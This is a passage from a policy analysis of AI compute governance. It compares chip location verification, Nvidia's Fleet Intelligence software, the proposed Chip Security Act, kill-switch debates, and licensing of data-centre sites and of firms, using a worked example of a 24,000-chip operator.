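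A shared allowance also requires the authority to decide what makes these 24,000 chips a group, since the chips cannot determine this themselves. They might share a building, an owner or a tenant. Once the authority picks one of these criteria, the permission in effect attaches to a site or a firm, and the chips only enforce it.

### Checking location by response time

Location verification by response time works like an echo. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance by fibre is:

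200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The distance is halved because the signal travels out and back. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometres, since cables rarely run straight and both the network and the chip add delay. A cautious authority would also allow for links faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 kilometres a second, the same reply puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Several landmarks in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

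Whether this is precise enough depends on the border. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, so a chip that replied to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds could not be in mainland China, by a wide margin. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule out China using a single landmark in Hanoi, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary delays could easily exceed that. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Some data centres in Singapore are closer than that to data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, so response times could not reliably show which country those chips were in, let alone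 which building.

A fast reply proves that whatever holds the chip's secret key was inside the circle at that moment, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested. O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator could assume that a slow reply means the chip is far away, but this would penalise honest operators with poor connections. Chips that are switched off, stored as spares or deliberately kept off the internet cannot reply at all, so the authority would have to give their owners another way to account for them.

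TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a correct location also does not identify the user. If a barred tenant rented time at site A, all 16,000 chips would still respond promptly from the right place.

The method would, however, help catch diversion that a register can miss. Dummy servers of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case might carry the right labels, but they could not sign a reply, and the real servers in China could not have replied quickly enough to a landmark in Southeast Asia. The method is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, whereas CNAS put the cost of 5,000 postal inspections at $11.8 million. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term.

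### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its own system, later called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It began as an optional service for monitoring the health of customers' chips, including their temperature and power use. Customers install a program that sends readings from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system assesses the chips' location from these readings and from communication delays.

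On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). They would use the software to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but it has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

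The system covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Older chips also get weaker protection. Cryptographic attestation is a signed proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia's technical description lists it for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The example operator's chips are all H100-class. If they are Nvidia's, the software could report where they are, but an inspector would have less reason to believe the report.

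The requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, not a law. Nvidia chooses which customers must meet it, runs the service that collects the evidence and earns money by selling those customers more chips. A government could use the evidence as one input, but it would need the power to demand the records and check a sample in person.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a legal requirement, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, that version would require location verification for advanced chips and oblige manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. In June, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga offered a more flexible version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

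*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the available methods and report to Congress. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, mainly countries under an American arms embargo. The rule would cover AI chips made for data centres and exclude ordinary processors and network switches.

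The definition of "chip security mechanism" covers much more than hardware. A mechanism can be a location check by response time, a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. That company must be American, the subsidiary of an American company or one that the department considers reliable. An American company or subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An exporter could therefore comply without any electronic tracking if the department accepted audits or statements in its case.

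The amendment also allows the department to keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and current end user. The department could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding exported chips to supply the information. This would amount to a register of American chips abroad. But the amendment uses the word "may", so a future administration could decide not to keep the record.

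The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or any other mechanism that hinders how a chip works, or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not forbid such measures either, because it preserves the department's existing powers under other laws. The department would review possible improvements every year for several years and could require stronger mechanisms later. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice.

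The requirements would not apply to the example operator if both its sites were in the United States. With site A in the United States and site B in Malaysia, the 8,000 chips at site B would need a mechanism if they were shipped there after the rule took effect. If they were already there, the duty would apparently begin only with their next transfer, although the department could still ask for their location and end user. An American operator might satisfy the rule with its own signed statement, while a Malaysian one would more likely need audits or response-time checks. The signed statement is the weakest evidence of the three because it relies on the word of the company that controls the chips, though the company would risk penalties under export law if the statement were false.

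The amendment attaches a duty to each exported chip but does not create a general licence to hold compute. It sets no limit on what the chip may do, and the chip would keep working if its owner ignored the duty. The amendment is designed to detect diversion, which does not require officials to know what the chips are computing.

The Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it. According to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. The sources said the Act had changed little, but the final text was unpublished, so some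 details of the June wording may differ. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the flexible definition remains. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia accepts location checks but opposes any means of disabling its chips remotely. When it introduced its monitoring software, it told CNBC, in a report carried by Vietnam Star, that "There is no kill switch" and that neither Nvidia nor anyone else could use the software to turn chips off. In August 2025 the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued on its blog that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the United States promoted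 in 1993 and later abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

The phrase "kill switch" can refer to two mechanisms that fail differently. A chip with a remote off-switch runs until someone sends a command to stop it, whereas a chip under offline licensing has an expiring allowance and stops unless someone renews it. If the authority's computers failed for a month, chips with an off-switch would keep running, but chips on weekly allowances would halt, interrupting the work of any hospitals or banks that rented them. Offline licensing is better at controlling diverted chips, which nobody can reach with a command, but it makes honest users depend on the authority always working properly.

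One risk Petrie considers is the theft of signing keys. A thief with the authority's key could issue unlimited allowances, and one with the manufacturer's key could make altered firmware look genuine. He suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, having outside researchers test the design, and paying rewards for reported flaws. These measures would help against theft but would do less about an honest mistake, such as a faulty firmware update that stops chips in many countries on the same day. An ordinary chip has no routine for refusing to work, and adding one creates more ways for it to stop by accident. Supporters can fairly reply that the risk is not entirely new, because owners already trust Nvidia to sign safe firmware. Location software carries much less of this risk because it only reads data, although it gives Nvidia a detailed view of its customers' equipment.

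Critics also warn that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded with satellites built without American parts and advertised as free of American controls. He fears the same outcome for chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence because American rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. The figures are little help in predicting whether a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would reject a chip because it reports its location.

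O'Gara and colleagues argue that verifying where chips are could increase sales, because officials would have less reason to extend export controls to countries suspected of passing chips on. The June amendment reflects this idea by requiring the department's first report to Congress to include any recommendations for relaxing export rules for chips with security mechanisms. However, O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls. Buyers would therefore be accepting tracking immediately, although the controls might never be relaxed.

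The Semiconductor Industry Association has also questioned whether tracking is possible, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Eastland points out that Nvidia, one of the companies behind similar objections, has now told foreign neoclouds to install tracking software. This undercuts the claim that locating chips by country may be infeasible, but it does not show that chips could safely enforce allowances, which is a much harder engineering problem.

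The hardest question about allowances is who would hold the signing keys. Petrie would have a regulator sign the files and let chipmakers only distribute them, because chipmakers might approve a bad application to avoid the publicity of refusing it. But if the regulator is American, every foreign buyer must accept that Washington could stop its data centres by not signing new allowances. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find it unacceptable. Letting each country sign for the chips on its own territory would reassure buyers, but the exporting country could no longer stop a government from licensing diverted chips.

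Several governments could share the power, but the voting rule would determine who could stop the chips. If all of ten governments had to sign, any one of them could halt every chip by refusing or being slow to sign. If six signatures were enough, stopping them would take five refusals, so six governments could overrule the other four. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems.

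## Licensing data-centre sites

A site licence permits a named operator to run AI compute at one address, up to a stated capacity. The authority counts all the chips at a site together, so it does not have to work out from thousands of separate meters which ones belong together. There are also far fewer sites to license than chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, compared with some 20 million frontier AI chips. Even if the number of large sites has doubled since then, 20 visits a week would be enough to inspect each of them once a year.

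### What the licence would contain

An authority drafting a licence for site A, where the example operator runs 16,000 chips, would start by setting the site's boundary. A licence for one building would leave out a second building next door that shares the same network, while a licence for the whole campus may take in other companies' servers. A workable boundary might be every hall the operator controls on the campus, with a plan showing where power and network cables enter so that inspectors could measure what goes in and out.

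The licence would also set a maximum capacity, in megawatts, chips or TPP. Site A's chips total 253 million TPP, so a limit of 260 million would leave room for about 400 more H100s. A power limit is easier to check, but the operator could replace its chips with much faster ones without seeking permission. It therefore makes sense to set the limit in TPP and use power readings to look for discrepancies.

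A security standard protects against theft of the chips and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The most detailed example comes from American guidelines for approved data centres abroad, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The guidelines banned windows in the server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. An outside assessor had to certify the site's cybersecurity every year.

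The licence should specify which rooms and records inspectors may see and how much notice they must give. The American guidelines required companies to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of their files and buildings. The licence would also name the operator, who would be responsible for meeting all these conditions even though a leasing company owns the chips and tenants use them.

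### What inspectors and outside observers can see

An outside observer can use a site's power supply to estimate the maximum number of chips it can run. If a site's grid connection and generators can deliver at most 22.4 megawatts, it cannot run more than 16,000 H100s at full load, assuming each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Below that limit, electricity use is a poor guide to the number of chips, because it also depends on the type of chip, the work the chips are doing and the efficiency of the building. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and that of the newer B200 as 1,000 watts. At those ratings, 16,000 H100s would draw 11.2 megawatts, the same as 11,200 B200s, which could do far more calculations.

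Satellite images of a site as large as site A can show buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment, but it is harder to tell whether a building contains AI chips. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which may require distinctive equipment, but Scher and Thiergart note that some H100s use air cooling. They also cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use, and conclude that most sites above a general size threshold would have no AI chips.

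Delivery and import records show how many chips should be at a site. Officials can compare these records with the site's metered power use, but only large discrepancies are informative. If importers had declared 16,000 H100s for site A and it drew only 3 megawatts six months later, officials would have good reason to visit. They would learn little from a reading of 15 megawatts instead of 16. Even a large gap can have an innocent explanation, since companies may not install chips until long after importing them, as Tom's Hardware points out.

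An inspector on site can check a sample of chips against the operator's records, as under a chip register, and can also see how the chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to limit the data that flows in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but it would be too slow for the chips to contribute efficiently to a large training run. An authority could make this limit a licence condition for sites that only run existing models, and inspectors could verify it without seeing any tenant's code.

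At other sites, the inspector would still not know who was using the chips or for what. The racks at site A look the same whether a tenant is training a large model or running a customer service chatbot. The building's operator may not know either. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says colocation operators, which provide space and power for other companies' equipment, may have "limited visibility over the ultimate users".

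One response is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs every job, a verifier checks the logs, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Site A has about 11.5 million chip-hours a month. If the operator could explain 95 per cent of them, the other 5 per cent would be enough for about 10²⁵ operations over a year, at 40 per cent of peak speed. The authority could then rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations on site A's chips alone, but not one of 10²⁵. Verifiers can check the logs by rerunning some jobs, but this could expose tenants' secrets unless they do it in a data centre that all sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

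### Where to set the threshold

The thresholds in existing proposals differ by a factor of about 6,000. The reporting threshold in the revoked American order of 2023, 10²⁰ operations a second, is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so it would never have added sites A and B together. Scher and Thiergart thought this threshold was probably too high for tracking compute effectively. The Data Center Moratorium bill in the United States Senate (S. 4214) uses 20 megawatts, and researchers studying how to verify AI treaties used 1 megawatt in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers, or their equivalent.

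The table assumes that each H100 accounts for between 1 kilowatt, without cooling, and 1.4 kilowatts with it.

| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Site A (16,000 chips) | Site B (8,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 | Below | Below |
| 20 MW | 14,000–20,000 | Depends on the definition | Below |
| 1 MW | 700–1,000 | Above | Above |
| 16 H100s | 16 | Above | Above |

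A law that set the licensing threshold at 20 megawatts without specifying what to measure would invite a dispute over whether site A needed a licence. The site's 16,000 chips have a combined rating of 11.2 megawatts. With the rest of the servers, they draw about 16 megawatts, at 1 kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s would put the site at 19.2 megawatts. With cooling, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 22.4 megawatts.

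One advantage of measuring power at the grid connection is that the electricity company keeps its own records. But a site in a hot country may need more cooling and so reach the licensing threshold with fewer chips. The law should also say whether the threshold applies to the site's capacity or its actual use, because if it applies to use, a half-empty building might need no licence until the operator filled it.

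A fixed power threshold also becomes more permissive as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If 20 megawatts is enough for 20,000 H100s today, then after t years it will support:

20,000 × 1.6ᵗ H100-equivalents

| Years from now | Compute that fits within 20 MW, in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Power needed for 20,000 H100-equivalents |
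|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 5 months | 20 MW |
| 1 | 32,000 | 3 months | 12.5 MW |
| 2 | 51,000 | 8 weeks | 7.8 MW |
| 3 | 82,000 | 5 weeks | 4.9 MW |
| 5 | 210,000 | 2 weeks | 1.9 MW |

After five years of upgrades, an operator could have ten times as much compute and still not need a licence. The authority could lower the power threshold every year, but at 1.9 megawatts it would cover many data centres that have nothing to do with AI. A threshold in TPP avoids both problems, although better training algorithms would also make it less effective over time. Officials could still use power consumption to find sites that should have applied for a licence.

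### The American programme for approved data centres

The closest thing to a site licence for AI chips was the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in October 2024. Under an older programme, approved companies in China and India could receive certain controlled goods without a separate export licence for each shipment. According to the Federal Register (2024), BIS extended this arrangement to data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. The programme was voluntary, and a company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary export licences.

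Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, disclose any dealings with organisations on American sanctions lists and describe the security at each site. They also had to explain how much compute each intended use would need and agree to visits by American officials. BIS and other agencies would consider whether the host government had given assurances that the technology would be used safely. After approval, the operator had to report every six months on its stock of chips, its customers and how each customer was using the compute. These reports would have covered things an inspector cannot see by looking at the racks, but officials would still have depended largely on what the operator told them.

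BIS tied the approval to specific data centres. A company could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. The example operator could have moved 500 chips from site A to site B if both sites were in the same country and BIS had approved both. If BIS had approved only site A, the operator would have needed separate permission.

BIS expected about ten applications. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) noted that BIS had not yet publicly named any approved data centre. It is unclear whether BIS approved any later.

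In January 2025 the Biden administration revised the programme as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls on chip exports. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes two new kinds of approval. Companies based in the United States or 17 partner countries and territories could apply for a universal authorisation, which covered sites in most of the world. Companies based elsewhere could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country. A company with universal authorisation still had to list the address of every data centre and give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new one. An operator that did not own its chips needed its own authorisation, so approving the leasing company would not have been enough for the example operator.

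The revised guidelines also barred a company with universal authorisation from placing more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one country outside the group of 18. If the example operator were American, owned all 24,000 chips and had site B in Malaysia, that site would hold a third of its compute and break the limit, however good its security was. Although the authorisation listed sites, this condition depended on the firm's total holdings.

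BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The guidelines remained in the published regulations until the November 2026 export rule abolished the data-centre authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The guidelines are therefore useful as a draft of a site licence, but there is almost no evidence of how one would work in practice.

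### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning a weaker scheme, in which data centres would have to disclose information but would not need a new permission to hold chips. The country has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants to know each site's operator, location, electricity use and chip imports. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would also have to identify their largest cloud customers, and that the government wants to follow each site throughout its life instead of checking it only at approval.

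Under the plan, a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 50 will have to pay for all 100. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from tying up electricity they do not need yet, but it would also make it expensive to reserve power for chips that had already left the country.

These duties are not yet in force. The Straits Times reported in November that the government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027 and that the disclosure duty will cover only chips under American export controls. An operator using only Chinese chips would apparently have nothing to declare. That is reasonable for enforcing American restrictions but would leave a gap in any general oversight of compute. The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites, according to Tom's Hardware.

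Malaysia also lacks basic records. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the minister told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers. His ministry also lacks details of data centres' customers in China, partly because operators never had to disclose them and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Malaysia could fill some of these gaps by requiring importers to declare at the border the site where each shipment of chips will be installed.

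Even full disclosure would not establish what operators are allowed to do. The minister initially did not plan to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, over allegations that it may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said that if the company was buying chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law would apply. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law extremely seriously, and the minister later said that agencies were carrying out checks. If Malaysia had licensed the site with conditions on who could use it, officials would at least have had a rule to check the company against.

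### Split, shared and undeclared sites

If a threshold applies to each site separately, an operator can have a lot of compute without needing a licence. For example, if the threshold is 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, an operator with one site at 16 megawatts and another at 8 would not need a licence for either, although together they use 24. This matters for oversight of AI development because developers can spread one training run over several sites.

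A licensing authority could count linked data centres as a single site. The November 2026 export rule does this for its own threshold, as Holland & Knight explain. Two sites totalling 24 megawatts would then count as one 24-megawatt site if they were linked, and separately if they were not. Since network connections can change between inspections, the operator would have to notify the authority before linking its sites.

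Alternatively, the authority could add up everything one operator runs, linked or not. This is simpler to check, but it could require a company with dozens of small, unconnected sites to get a licence. It would also miss a tenant that rented from two operators. A compromise would use two thresholds. Every site above 1 megawatt would file a short declaration, and an operator would need full site licences once its total declared AI compute passed the equivalent of 20 megawatts. The authority would then know about site B from the start and could license both sites without imposing the same burden on every small data centre.

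Shared buildings cause a different problem. Suppose site B occupied one part of a building where three other companies each used 5 megawatts. The building would use 23 megawatts in total, which is above the threshold. If the authority licensed the building, the landlord would be responsible for chips it did not own and users it might not know. If it licensed each company's hall instead, all four would fall below the threshold.

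The authority could instead divide the duties between the landlord and the companies running the chips. The landlord would report who occupied each hall, how much power it used and when equipment entered or left. The companies would be responsible for the chips and for checking their own customers. In the Malaysian re-export cases, the landlord's records of equipment leaving the building might have alerted officials.

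Some sites may never be declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres when verifying an international agreement. But they accept that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where there is less reason to expect determined evasion.

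An ordinary company would probably find it harder than a government to hide an unlicensed site, because its employees, electricity supplier or chip supplier might report it. A government hiding a site from other governments could rely on much more secrecy. Domestic regulators could also forbid suppliers from delivering large orders of AI chips to unlicensed addresses. This would work best for new chips, since private resales and chips already in circulation are harder to trace.

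### Legal limits on inspection

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a private building. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a specific violation if the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A rule that made data centres hand over customer lists on demand could face the same objection.

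The court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *Patel* it listed only four that it had recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Congress would take a risk by assuming that data centres would join them. A site licensing law could instead provide for warrants and a quick review of disputed requests for records. Inspectors could still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the operator. Choosing sites at random would be one way to show that the inspection plan was neutral.

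Companies may also object to what inspectors could learn inside a data centre. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who could be trusted as a verifier and whether inspections would expose personal data or trade secrets. They mainly discuss checks built into chips, and recommend that these collect only the information needed to confirm the declared use. The same principle could apply to site inspections, since an inspector who only needs to count a site's chips has no reason to copy tenants' files or see their training data.

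American inspectors would need the host country's consent as well as the operator's to visit a foreign site. The Data Center Validated End-User programme addressed this by seeking assurances from the host government and requiring applicants to agree in advance to visits. Malaysia's minister has offered to give American officials information about specific sites on request. That would avoid a dispute over sovereignty, but the United States would have to rely on records that Malaysia does not yet have.

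Some buildings also contain government systems that outside inspectors are unlikely to see. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities because verification would become much harder. At civilian sites that also hold classified equipment, the authority could require the operator to keep its AI chips in a separate hall with its own power meter and network connection.

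### Revoking a site licence

Revoking a site licence cuts off innocent tenants, so an authority needs milder options. The Data Center Validated End-User programme allowed BIS to revoke an approval entirely or in part. Revocation would probably have mainly stopped new shipments, while chips already at the site kept running. Companies could still have lost their approval through no fault of their own, because the January 2025 guidelines allowed BIS to revoke a national authorisation if either government withdrew from the arrangement between them.

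A domestic authority could act in stages. Suppose a tenant using 2,000 of site A's chips has broken the rules. The authority could lower the site's limit from 253 million to about 222 million TPP and order the operator to stop serving that tenant. The operator could not rent those 2,000 chips to someone else until it had improved its checks, but the other tenants would be unaffected. If the operator were at fault, the authority could approve a different company to run the building. The chips and tenants could stay, although the new operator would need time to take over the staff and systems.

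Acting in stages would be less useful if the government had ordered a pause in AI development. Tenants would need some notice to move their data and find another supplier, but in 30 days site A could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The authority would therefore want to stop large training runs immediately and give other users more time. To do that, it would need reliable information about what each tenant was doing.

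## Licensing firms

A firm licence allows one company to own, run, rent out or use AI compute, normally above some total amount, wherever the chips are. The company can open a new site or replace every chip without a fresh application, though it may have to report the change. A site inspector can count the chips a tenant uses but usually cannot tell what the tenant is doing with them. Most of that information is in companies' contracts, bills and computer logs, which the authority can demand as a condition of the licence.

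### Which company needs the licence

Suppose a cloud provider rents 10,000 of the example operator's chips at site A and sells time on them under its own brand. An AI developer then rents 6,000 of those chips to train a model. The leasing company, the operator, the cloud provider and the developer now each have some control over the same 6,000 chips.

| Company | What it knows | What it can stop |
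|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | Who took delivery of the chips, and where | Little, until the lease ends or the operator stops paying |
| Operator | How many chips are running, and for which direct customer | Any chip at either site |
| Cloud provider | The developer's name, payments and hours of use | The developer's account |
| AI developer | What it is training, and why | The training run |

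The operator could switch off the developer's chips but might not know who the developer is, because it contracts only with the cloud provider. A licence meant to prevent diversion therefore fits the owner or operator best, while one meant to oversee training fits the developer. But if the authority licensed only developers, it might never learn of one that didn't apply. It could reduce that risk by barring cloud providers from accepting very large orders from unlicensed customers.

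One corporate group often fills several of these roles. Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in partnership with, a few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centres rather than on the buildings. They would also count compute that a company supplies to itself, because otherwise an AI company with its own data centres could escape the rules by having no outside customer.

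### A licence for each stage

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, describes how a government could license data-centre operators and AI developers separately. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where it lets others train advanced models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model in one of them, and later for a deployment licence to offer the finished model to customers.

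Each licence would carry conditions suited to its stage. The data-centre licence could require secure hardware and buildings, and the development licence could require tests for dangerous capabilities during training. After release, the developer might have to monitor how people used the model. Smith also considers a single deployment licence with conditions that cover training, but a regulator who first looked at the model when the developer applied to deploy it could be too late to stop a foreign government from stealing it. A developer that used its model only internally might never apply for a deployment licence.

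The plan depends on tests that are still immature. Smith accepts that leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training and releasing their models. An authority could verify a data centre's security before training started, but it would have much less evidence for deciding whether the model would be safe.

### The argument for regulating the whole company

Stages are also hard to separate when developers keep changing a model after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate the large companies that develop leading AI, whatever models they are working on. They discuss safety rules for developers in general and take no position on how strict the rules should be, but much of their argument applies to compute licences.

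Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the difficulty of measuring a training run. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at coding than many larger models, but almost certainly used too little compute to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill of that year. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data or to repeat work after a failed run, and whether a model's regulatory status should pass to a more efficient successor it helped to design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect states to give different answers and companies to favour whichever kept them below the threshold. This is a good reason for a compute licence to count all the compute a company controls, which is easier to establish than the amount it used for one model.

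Some of the risks also have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. An inspector who checked only its chips or its finished models could miss all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison works well for a developer or cloud provider, but less well for the leasing company, which has little influence over the chips once it has delivered them.

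The leading AI companies change more slowly than their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten of these companies, few enough for a regulator with a small expert staff to follow closely. Each could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model.

### New entrants, spin-offs and small firms with large compute

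As an example of a threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. That would spare most start-ups. It would also leave out some companies with a great deal of compute. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a price chosen for illustration, the compute for the run would cost:

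69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

A company could therefore pay for seven such runs in a year before its compute bill alone reached $1 billion.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to verify from company accounts but a poor measure of what a new company can do, because investors may give a developer billions before it sells anything. The table compares the thresholds for four imaginary developers.

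| Developer | Over $1 billion on AI research and development | SB 53's heavier duties | Any run above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up spending $1.5 billion this year, with no revenue and one run above 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm spending $200 million, mostly on one such run, with $50 million of revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software group with $5 billion of revenue, spending $300 million on AI including one such run | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
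| Firm with $2 billion of revenue, spending $1.2 billion on many smaller general-purpose models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these tests would cover the example operator, because it trains no models. Even if it rented out every chip all year at $2 an hour, its revenue would be only about $420 million.

Spin-offs create a related gap, because a developer that spent $1.2 billion a year could split into two equal companies, each below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few leading developers any artificial split would be obvious. This is a good answer if the same people still own both halves, but not if the companies really are independent, since a common-control test would rightly treat them as separate.

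The reply is also weaker for a compute licence with a low threshold, because many more companies own or rent a thousand chips than develop leading models. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chip stock includes 3.36 million chips whose owners are small or unknown.

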